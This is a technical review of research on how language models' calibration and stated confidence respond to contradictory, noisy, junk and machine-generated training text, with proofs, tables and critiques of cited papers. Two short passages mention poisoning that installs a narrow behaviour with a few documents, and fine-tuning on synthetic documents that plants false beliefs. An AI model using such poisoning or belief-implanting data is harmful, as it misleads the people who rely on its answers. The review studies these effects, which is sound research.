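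On some questions, a model's most common answer, counting all its wordings, might make up 70% of its samples but be right on only 60% of those questions. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 9/14 and rescaling the total to 1. Its confidence would fall to 60%, and its average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. If training has already made all such easy improvements, the model must be calibrated.

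Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a short proof for a simpler form of calibration. Let *a* be the probability the model gives to a group of answers and *b* the frequency of those answers in the text. Multiplying their probabilities by *s* and rescaling changes the average loss by

$$\Delta(s) = -b\log s + \log(1-a+as)$$

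The slope of this curve at *s* = 1 is *a* − *b*. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so slightly reducing *s* lowers the loss. A small change in *s* can lower the loss unless *a* equals *b*.

Nakkiran and colleagues call a group of answers with the same meaning a class. They consider all adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the model's top class depending on how confident the model is. A model is locally loss-optimal if none of these adjustments would reduce its loss. Only one of the several steps in the full argument has a complete proof.

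| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated about classes of answers exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for these adjustments. | Full proof |
| A base model is close to loss-optimal for any adjustment it could easily learn. | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker version |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed across classes. | Proof that a small circuit could compute them, but not that training would find it |
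| Base models that can make this prediction before answering are semantically calibrated. | Conjecture, with experimental support |

The last two steps require a prediction because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model has to adjust the probability of its first word, before it has written enough to show whether the answer will be "Paris" or "The capital is Paris". It has to predict how often it would give each answer, but not which answer is right.

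Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 answers to each question and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning.

The base models were well calibrated on direct answers whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, even though they got fewer answers right. When the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident. This difference between base and instruction-tuned models fits the theory, which covers training with log loss but not training that maximizes a reward.

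A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B supports this explanation. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example dialogues with log loss were both better calibrated than a version that had also been trained to favor some answers over others (preference training).

Chain-of-thought also disrupted calibration on math problems, even in base models. A model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much smaller than its accuracy.

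The researchers tested the condition about prediction directly by training small add-ons to five base models, each of which predicted the distribution of its model's final answers from the question alone. Across the five models and three answer styles, calibration was better where the add-on's predictions were more accurate. This is only a correlation across 15 cases, and most of the poor results came from chain-of-thought answers.

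An extension of the theory to several kinds of text suggests that a model will be calibrated on each kind separately if it can predict its own answers and tell the kinds apart. Junk in the corpus then needn't harm calibration on ordinary questions. But the theory concerns calibration against text like the training data, which isn't always true. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

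They leave stated confidence out of their study, and the argument doesn't apply to it. Suppose a model says it is 70% sure on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Changing the statement to "60%" would lower the loss only if the training text had "60%" at that point. Log loss depends on how well the model predicts the number in the text, not on whether the model's own answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for models built specifically for numbers, describes a model as having learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

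People's confidence carries some information about whether they are right, and a model could learn this from text. But its stated confidence would then only be as reliable as the writers'. In practice, a model's stated confidence also differs from the probability it assigns to its answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that stated confidence varied between sampled answers to the same question even when the answers meant the same thing.

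### Calibrated models and false statements

A model can be calibrated about meanings and still produce many false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assumed that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are things that appear only once, about 20% of further observations will be things the sample doesn't contain. A calibrated model must therefore assign a total probability of about 20% to statements that aren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and almost all of them are false.

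Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know", first in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and then in the 2026 paper. With at least 99% probability, the rate of false answers satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge r - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *r* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the calibration error. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *r* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and the model is calibrated, the error rate must be at least 18%. The original bound is useless here because its term for wrong answers would be 300/364, or 82%.

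This result applies to base models and doesn't make false statements inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training can reduce them while worsening calibration, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a model can decline to answer. The bound also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under much the same assumptions that any model, calibrated or not, will with high probability produce false statements if it produces statements outside its training data. More training data doesn't remove the problem.

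The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible is unrealistic in science, where existing knowledge makes some guesses better than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a "frontier" of plausible statements, some true and some false. They trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once, and tested whether the models could produce chemical formulas and DNA changes that researchers had reported after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on larger shares of these facts made more correct discoveries, so the probability a model gives to unseen statements isn't simply a defect.

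Incoherent pages can't explain all of a model's false answers. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination "is not purely garbage-in garbage-out", although they expect errors in the training data to make it worse. A confident false answer is therefore not evidence that a model has learned from flawed text, since a model trained on a perfectly clean corpus would also give some.

Template pages fit the theory in one respect. Under the theory, anything in the source text counts as a fact, so "Chance of snow in Ashby on 4 May: 47%" is a fact that appears once. A calibrated model trained on many such pages should invent forecasts for other towns and dates about as often as these one-off forecasts occur. Removing the template pages would stop the model from inventing these forecasts, but not from inventing birthdays.

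### Where the damage should appear

Suppose someone uses the template's wording to ask a base model for the chance of snow on 4 May in Oldby, another invented town. Each reply would contain an arbitrary number, such as 83%. Across 50 samples, the replies would be scattered over dozens of numbers, and the most common might appear two or three times. The model's semantic confidence would therefore be only a few percent, which fairly reflects how little information it has. The contradictions in the text make the sampled answers vary, but each stated probability still looks as definite as a real forecast.

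| Kind of confidence | On ordinary prompts | On prompts that resemble junk |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Little change | Calibrated about the text, uninformative about the world |
| Semantic | Little change | Low where the pages conflict, which is appropriate |
| Stated | Slight change, if any | The largest errors, especially when the model samples its number |

The theory thus predicts damage mainly to stated confidence, and mainly on prompts that resemble the incoherent text, probably including requests for match predictions, stock forecasts or local weather probabilities. The prompt's format may also matter. A calibration test that asks only for "Probability: __%" after each answer gives the model fewer signs of ordinary writing than a conversation does, so it might show more damage than most users would see.

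The prediction for ordinary prompts is less certain because it assumes the model keeps what it learns from junk separate from what it learns elsewhere, and a real model stores both in the same parameters. If training on random percentages weakened the general connection between a stated number and the evidence for it, the model's answers could get worse even on prompts that look nothing like a snow forecast. The mixture formula doesn't account for this possible effect, and only training experiments can show how large it is.

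## What happens when models are trained on contradictory, random or machine-made text?

No known experiment varies only the probability language in the training text, so the nearest evidence comes from models trained on contradictory answers, strings of random tokens, junk social media posts and text written by models. Most of these experiments measured how well the models predicted text or answered questions. The few that measured confidence took it from the models' probabilities rather than asking the models to state it.

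### Changing the wording of confidence

Two studies come close to changing probability language itself. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added expressions of confidence to statements of fact and measured how this affected the calibration of the probabilities models gave those statements. Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident". Some effects ran against the meaning of the words. For example, adding "certainly" made two instruction-tuned Gemma models less overconfident.

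The researchers suggest that numerical phrases may work less reliably because they are rarer in training text. If so, models trained on many pages of meaningless percentages would see fewer sensible uses to offset them than models trained on pages that misuse "possibly". But the study changed only the text given to models during the test, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from different training text.

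*Believe It or Not* (2025) changed the training text, but it varied labels of falsity instead of probabilities. It fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as facts, and some of the documents opened with a notice that they were fabricated. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that these documents were untrustworthy, but training on them could still make the models treat the claims as true. The notices weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims.

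This suggests that a model may not ignore a page just because it is obviously nonsense. It also differs from the result of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models made somewhat more use of definitions with a reliable label. Their training had already included many examples showing which label was reliable, whereas a notice at the top of a document is just one more sentence to predict.

### Two answers to every problem

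The theory in the previous section predicts that a model will give each of two conflicting claims a probability that matches its frequency. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found roughly this when it fine-tuned four models on pairs of conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave each 0.37. Models trained without the conflict gave the first version between 0.60 and 0.66.

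Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model favors correct answers when wrong answers are equally common in its training text. Krestnikov generated 5,000 math problems with step-by-step solutions and included each problem twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule.

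For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random error might give 2*x* + 11. A false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets gives 2*x* + 5, and it would produce the same mistake on every similar problem.

To measure a model's preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for a problem, including those that never appeared in the corpus. For random errors, there were 12 on average. If the model gives the right solution a probability of *c* and the *n* wrong ones probabilities of $w_1$ to $w_n$, the score is the right solution's share of the total:

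$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, because right and wrong solutions are equally common. Its score doesn't depend on whether it has memorized which error appeared in the text. Wrong solutions get half the probability in total, whether that half all goes to the memorized error or is divided among all 12 errors.

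Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch, with four runs for each size and kind of error.

| Parameters | Share of the right answer, random errors | Share of the right answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the right answer nine percentage points more often than it appeared in the training text. A second corpus, built differently, produced almost the same figure at this model size, 59.4%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the right answer.

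Small models give a lot of probability to solutions that appear nowhere in their training text. This lowers the right answer's share, so their low figures don't mean that they gave wrong solutions from that text more probability than right ones. On a related set of problems with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the right answer's share was only 64.1% for the smallest model, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50% because its solutions were shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

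The type of error also affected what the models wrote. With 86 million parameters, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained on false rules. The first model may have done better without giving right answers more probability. A model that always writes its most likely solution can be right when the correct solution has only 40% of the probability, if the rest is split among many wrong ones.

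### Why pairwise accuracy overstated the effect

Earlier studies of contradictory training data usually measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model scores the right answer higher than a single wrong one. On problems with random errors, Krestnikov's largest model reached 87.4%, and even the smallest reached 71.7%.

Most of this apparent preference arises because probability is split among the wrong answers. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 errors will appear. It assigns 50% probability to the right answer and about 4% to each error. The right answer is more probable than any single error, so pairwise accuracy is 100%, even though the model assigns equal probability to the solution being right or wrong.

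Krestnikov showed this with a further experiment on the smallest model. Using two false rules instead of one, with a random choice between them for each problem, raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the right answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov treated the increase in pairwise accuracy as important evidence that models prefer answers that are easier to compress. In the latest version, Krestnikov withdraws that argument, along with the claims that models of every size favor the right answer over random errors and that the preference grows with the complexity of the false rule.

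The same mistake would be easy to make in a test of probability language. If half of the pages about an event contained "70%" and the rest contained random percentages, a model trained on them could give "70%" far more probability than any other figure. An experimenter who compared "70%" with one random figure might conclude that the model had learned to ignore the random pages, even though the random figures together still had about half of the total probability.

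### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov then varied how predictable the wrong answer was. Each wrong product in the corpus was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. As an invented example, if the offset is 6 when the second number ends in 3, the corpus gives 24 × 13 as 318 instead of 312. A model can learn this pattern from enough problems.

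In other versions, the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. In still others, it depended on a calculation involving every number in the problem, which no model learned. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. The baseline was always between 50% and 51.3%.

| Errors in the training text | Share of the right answer across model sizes |
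|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| Pattern that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Pattern based on two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| Pattern based on one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No errors | 96.4–99.0% |

The model slightly favored the right answer over random errors, but it favored the wrong answer when it could learn which error to expect. This reversal appeared at all five sizes.

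The models may not have come to prefer the false answers, though. A share below 50% could also mean that they gave the right answer less probability and spread the rest over many wrong ones. In the model with 474 million parameters, the right answer still got 65.1% of the combined probability of that answer and the error produced by the one-digit pattern. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have learned arithmetic better from one than from another.

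The model with 86 million parameters still favored the right answer over one simple error. When Krestnikov added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem but kept the later steps correct, the right answer's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov doesn't know why the result for this rule differed from those for the main false rules.

Models may therefore absorb patterned nonsense more readily than random nonsense. The snow template draws its percentages at random, so it resembles the first row of the table. Another script might always give the home team a 62% chance, or set the chance by the length of the team's name. Its forecasts would be just as worthless, but a model could learn the pattern. In the earlier calculation, too, a template that printed one fixed figure was more dangerous than one that printed random figures.

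The comparison between Krestnikov's experiments and web text has limits. Each wrong solution in the experiments competed with a right one for the same problem, whereas a web page with an invented forecast may have no accurate counterpart. The right solutions also shared rules that a model could apply to other problems, and it's less obvious what rule would connect all the sensible probability claims on the web. Finally, the experiments measured the probability of an answer and didn't test whether the model would state its confidence in that answer accurately.

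Web corpora also rarely contain equal amounts of correct and incorrect text. When Krestnikov included four random errors for each right solution, a model that followed frequencies would have given the right answer a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. Frequency had a much larger effect when the errors were consistent. When 80% of the solutions followed the same false rule, the smallest model scored the false answer higher in 90% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure in this case because each problem has only one false answer.

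### Random tokens

Some noise in web crawls is not language, such as text garbled by a decoding error. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this noise by adding random tokens to OpenWebText, a public web corpus. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on text with 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% noise.

The noise had surprisingly little effect on how well the models predicted clean text. With 5% noise the loss rose by 0.2%, and with 20% it rose by about 1%. On text from Wikipedia and research papers, the models trained with noise even did slightly better.

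Their explanation is that random tokens and ordinary text don't begin the same way. A model can recognize gibberish after a few tokens, so what it learns about continuing gibberish barely affects how it continues English. In the previous section's terms, gibberish has almost no weight when the prompt is ordinary text.

That explanation doesn't extend to incoherent probability claims. "Rovers to win:" could begin a careful forecast or a worthless one, and a model may have little to distinguish them by before the percentage appears. The result is therefore reassuring about garbled text, but fluent nonsense could have a larger effect at the same share of the corpus.

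Ru and colleagues also tested how useful the models were for classifying text, for example by whether a review was positive. They kept each model fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal representations. The classifier was either linear, meaning it only weighs and adds up features, or a small neural network.

| Noise in pretraining | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small network |
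|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% random | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% random | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% concentrated | 69.8% | 71.1% |

According to the paper's table, the accuracy drop of about 1.5% mentioned in the introduction occurred only with concentrated noise and the linear classifier. Ordinary random noise made no consistent difference.

For the concentrated noise, the researchers drew token numbers from a bell curve, so that about two-thirds of the noise came from roughly 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Models learned to predict this noise more easily. The model trained on it also predicted clean text better than the one trained on the same amount of ordinary noise, but did worse with the linear classifier. What a model has learned can therefore change even when its loss changes only slightly, and the same could be true of its calibration.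 The small network's normal accuracy suggests that the useful information was still in the model but harder to extract.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that inserting random tokens can disrupt training much more when the tokens come from a set of only five than when they come from the full vocabulary. They trained models with up to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 runs per setting, and counted how often training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. Deeper models were more vulnerable, and one with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise.

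The researchers found that it hardly mattered which five tokens they used, and their noise interrupted ordinary sentences at random points. A page of percentage forecasts is far more regular, so its ten digits are a poor comparison for those five tokens. The result mainly shows that the small effects in GPT-2 don't hold for every kind of noise or every model.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to use earlier noise to predict later noise, so they measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Before pretraining, they briefly trained some models on artificial sequences that looked random but had a hidden structure. During pretraining on noisy text, attention from one corrupted token to another gradually became weaker in these models than in models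 without the extra stage.

The extra stage also made pretraining more efficient. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 49% less natural text to reach the same loss as an ordinary model. The benefit also appeared on clean data, but it generally grew with the amount of noise. It appeared on naturally noisy pages from FineWeb too, which resemble real junk text more than random tokens do. Guo and colleagues evaluated the models mainly by their loss, so the effect on confidence is unknown.

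### Junk posts from social media

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four instruction-tuned models on human-written posts from Twitter (now X), then gave them a short round of instruction training. They defined junk posts in two ways. The first definition covered posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. The second used a language model to identify superficial topics and attention-grabbing language.

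The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on hard school science questions when it reasoned step by step. It scored 77.2% before the extra training.

| Share of junk in the extra training | Junk defined by popularity and length | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

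Short, popular posts caused a steady decline, but junk defined by its content did harm only when it made up all of the extra training. Replacing a fifth of that junk with better posts prevented the drop. The first column also starts five points below the original model, so training on long, unpopular posts did some damage too.

The most common new failure was that models cut short or skipped their reasoning. This may partly be a style learned from short posts. When the model answered the same questions directly, its accuracy fell much less, from 46.2% when the training data had no short, popular posts to 41.6% when it had nothing else. Xing and colleagues found that more instruction training and more pretraining on clean text helped but didn't fully restore performance, so the change seems to affect more than the format of the answers.

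Shorter reasoning could improve or worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. But a model that skips a check could make more mistakes while remaining just as confident. The benchmarks covered reasoning, long documents, safety and personality, so they can't show whether calibration improved or worsened.

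The experiment also trained models on concentrated junk text after their main training. In pretraining, incoherent forecasts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens and would almost certainly make up much less than 20% of the text. However, poisoning research that Krestnikov cites found that a small, nearly constant number of documents can install a narrow behavior in a model, so we can't conclude that such pages are harmless just because they are a small share of the corpus.

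### Mixing in text from other models

Training on machine-made text doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Much of the concern comes from research on model collapse, in which successive models train on their predecessors' output and gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of large-scale pretraining on such text. Models trained on a suitable kind and amount of synthetic data predicted held-out text no worse, and sometimes substantially better. Training on synthetic textbooks worked less well and produced some of the patterns associated with collapse.

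These results don't settle what happens to confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues found that synthetic data and instruction tuning were among the main causes of miscalibration. Most developers use both, so their effects can be hard to separate in a finished model.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a more direct test in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned Pythia models, an open series with up to 12 billion parameters, on data in which up to half of the examples came from the models themselves. They report that 30% synthetic data raised the 6.9-billion-parameter model's ECE on grade-school math problems from 0.08 to 0.14, while its accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. They conclude that worsening calibration can be an early sign that accuracy will fall.

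These figures aren't reliable enough to support that conclusion. For the same model, task, proportion and round of training, the paper gives an accuracy of 23.8% in the table about repeated training but 19.3% in three other tables. If the lower figure is correct, accuracy fell by a fifth in the same round that calibration worsened, so there would have been no early warning.

Similarly, the paper's formula for a safe proportion of synthetic data gives about 15% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 16% for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the researchers report in the text that these models tolerated about 23% and 27%. Until they explain the differences, the reported rise in ECE is at best a reason to repeat the experiment.

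### Training a model on its own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested the same idea, that calibration fails before accuracy, in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its answers without checking them. The new model answered the same questions and was fine-tuned on those answers, and so on for five rounds. They repeated the standard procedure three times. They tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities the models gave the answer letters as a measure of confidence.

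By the planned test, one run supported the hypothesis and the other two were inconclusive. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the three runs, so the experiment can't show that worsening calibration predicts a later fall in accuracy.

The original model was already so overconfident that it had little room to get worse. Its average confidence was 96.3%, although it answered only 57.3% of the questions correctly. Sumit and colleagues therefore softened its probabilities first. They divided the logarithm of each option's probability, $z_i$, by a temperature *T* and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

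$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They set the temperature *T* to about 10.5 so that the starting model was roughly calibrated. With two options, this turns a 99% to 1% split into 61% to 39%. They used the same temperature for the later models so that any new overconfidence would be visible.

After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7%, almost the same as at the start, but average confidence was 4.9 percentage points too high. Overall, the model was still nearly as good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. But among the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

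Training on one's own output doesn't have to increase confidence. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, a large sample of its answers will contain the same proportions, and its current probabilities are already the best way to predict them. More generally, log loss gives no average push in any direction when the training answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution *p*:

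$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in a quantity as the model's parameters change. The sum on the right doesn't change because probabilities always add up to 1.

The experiment departed from this ideal case in two ways. The first was truncation, a common way to avoid strange outputs. At each step, the program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If one token had a probability of 96%, the model always wrote it, so the next model was trained on text where it appeared 100% of the time and learned to give it a higher probability. Only one token was left to choose from at 73% of the steps at the start, and at 90% after five rounds.

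The second departure was that the model trained on each answer twice. It had sampled only one answer to each question, so the second pass pulled it further toward that answer and away from the alternatives. The repetition accounted for most of the increase in certainty. Without truncation or repetition, the variety of the model's answers stayed the same over the five rounds, though the researchers ran this version only once.

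| How the model trained in each round | Average confidence minus accuracy after five rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On its own answers, two passes | +4.9 points | 56.7% |
| On its own answers, one pass | −1.7 points | 56.9% |
| On the more confident half of its answers (one run) | +4.6 points | 56.2% |
| On a random half of its answers | −0.3 points | 56.4% |
| On its own answers and reference answers, half each | −19.0 points | 56.9% |

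Adding the dataset's reference answers made the model strongly underconfident without noticeably changing its accuracy. So the effect of machine-made text on calibration varies, and mixing it with better text can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. Selecting the answers the model was most confident about seems to increase overconfidence compared with selecting a random half, but this result comes from one run.

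Unlike the model in this experiment, a new model trained on web text learns mainly from text by people and other models, and from much more than 3,000 short answers. Sumit and colleagues also measured confidence in answer letters, which may behave differently from confidence that a model states as a percentage. They tested all of these training methods on one small model, and the main differences were only a few percentage points.

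Still, both causes of the extra certainty could affect generated web pages. A site that publishes the same generated paragraph on hundreds of pages repeats it much as a second pass would, unless deduplication removes the copies. Truncation could make generated forecasts more alike. If a model's most likely figure for a home win is 65%, truncated sampling will produce that figure more often than the model's probabilities imply. These forecasts would be no better informed, but they would be more patterned than random numbers, and Krestnikov's results suggest that a new model might then learn them more easily.

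## Does a model's stated confidence come from its training text or from its own knowledge?

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured the probabilities that models assign to text. Contradictory or machine-made pages could also change the confidence a model states, depending on where that confidence comes from.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra and says it is 95% sure. It might be imitating people, who tend to write that number when someone asks how sure they are, or the number might reflect an internal signal, specific to this question and answer, that the answer is probably right. Whatever the model knows about Canberra also comes from its training data, but the number depends on the particular answer only if the model is assessing itself. Pages full of arbitrary percentages could do a lot of harm if stated confidence is mostly imitation, but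 they probably matter less if it is mostly self-assessment.

### Tracing confidence back to documents

The most direct attempt to find the text behind a stated confidence is *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, by Xia, Schoenegger and Roth. They used open models from the OLMo family, whose makers publish the training data, and 4,817 questions from five collections. For each question, the method has five steps:

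1. Ask the model the question, then ask for the probability that its answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Search the training data for the ten documents that best match the words of the question and answer, and the ten that best match the words of the confidence request and the stated number.
3. For each document, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that document would shift the model's parameters. Do the same for the test exchange.
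4. Measure how closely each document's gradient agrees with that of the exchange.
5. Compare every question-related document with every confidence-related one, and count which has the higher score.

The score in step 4 is the cosine similarity between the document's gradient $g_d$ and the exchange's gradient $g_t$:

$$\psi = \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\|g_d\|\,\|g_t\|}$$

The score is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. A high score means that a small step of training on the document should also make the exchange more probable. The final ratio is the number of comparisons in which the question-related document scores higher, divided by the number in which the confidence-related document does. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model's confidence depends more on text about the subject than on text about confidence.

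The table combines results for pretraining and post-training data. The third column converts the ratio to a percentage, ignoring ties.

| Model | Ratio | Comparisons won by question-related documents | Ratio without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty without having learned when they are justified. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", the older OLMo-7B also had high scores for documents that contained the word "confidence" but were unrelated to the singer.

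The percentages are less dramatic than that conclusion, since question-related documents still won 44% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B. Other summaries of the same scores also give different results. In more than half of the tests on OLMo-7B, the most influential document was a confidence-related one from pretraining, although that model's ratio is above 1. For OLMo2-13B, question-related documents had higher average scores than confidence-related ones, although its ratio is below 1.

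### What the tracing method can't detect

The last column of the table gives the ratio after the researchers removed the stated confidence from the exchange. The ratio hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the method is robust, but this also points to a serious weakness. They define the gradient over the whole exchange, and the stated confidence is only a few tokens at the end. If removing those tokens makes almost no difference, the ratio can't explain why the model's stated confidence was 0.9 rather than 0.6.

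Another limitation is that the search matches words rather than meanings. A page that says "Rovers to win: 62%" shares almost no words with a request for the probability that an answer is correct, so the search would miss most of the incoherent pages described earlier and be more likely to find a questionnaire or a statistics exercise. Xia and colleagues also don't separate documents that use probabilities sensibly from those that don't, so even a strong influence from confidence-related text wouldn't show that the misuse of probabilities was responsible.

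They searched an index of Dolma v1.7, the corpus their appendix lists as the pretraining data for all the OLMo models. The two OLMo 2 models belong to a later generation and may not have been trained on exactly this version. The method would not reveal a mismatch, because a researcher can compute a gradient for any document, including one the model never saw.

Finally, nobody retrained a model without the supposedly influential documents. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual documents can be poor predictors of the effect of retraining, so they use the ratio only to describe sets of questions, not single answers. The ratios are an interesting first attempt, but they are weak evidence that models imitate confidence and even weaker evidence about the effect of incoherent pages.

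### Why models keep saying 90, 95 and 100

The numbers models give for their confidence are better evidence for imitation. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, grade-school math and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's confidence ratings.

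| Model | Most common value | How often | Correct when it gave that value | Share of top three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

None of the models used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Clustering alone doesn't make a model miscalibrated, but each model's most common value was 10 to 29 percentage points too high.

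Dai and Wang then changed the scale on which the models rated their confidence. If a model adapts to a scale from 0 to 73, it should give about 66 to an answer it would have rated 90%. But 71% to 83% of the ratings on this scale were multiples of five, which make up only a fifth of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and as many as 21% of one model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings mostly stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and they became less informative.

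A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Dai and Wang measured metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when confidence captures all the information available about whether an answer is right and 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness. Across the six models and a seventh, smaller one, it averaged 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. The ECE was also lower on the 0–20 scale. For GPT-5.2, for example, it was 0.05 instead of 0.08.

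Some of the paper's figures contradict each other, however. It reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 21% of those were wrong, which comes to 14.4% of all its answers. It was wrong 22% of the time overall, so about two-thirds of its wrong answers had a confidence of 100. A right answer can at best tie with these, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.67.

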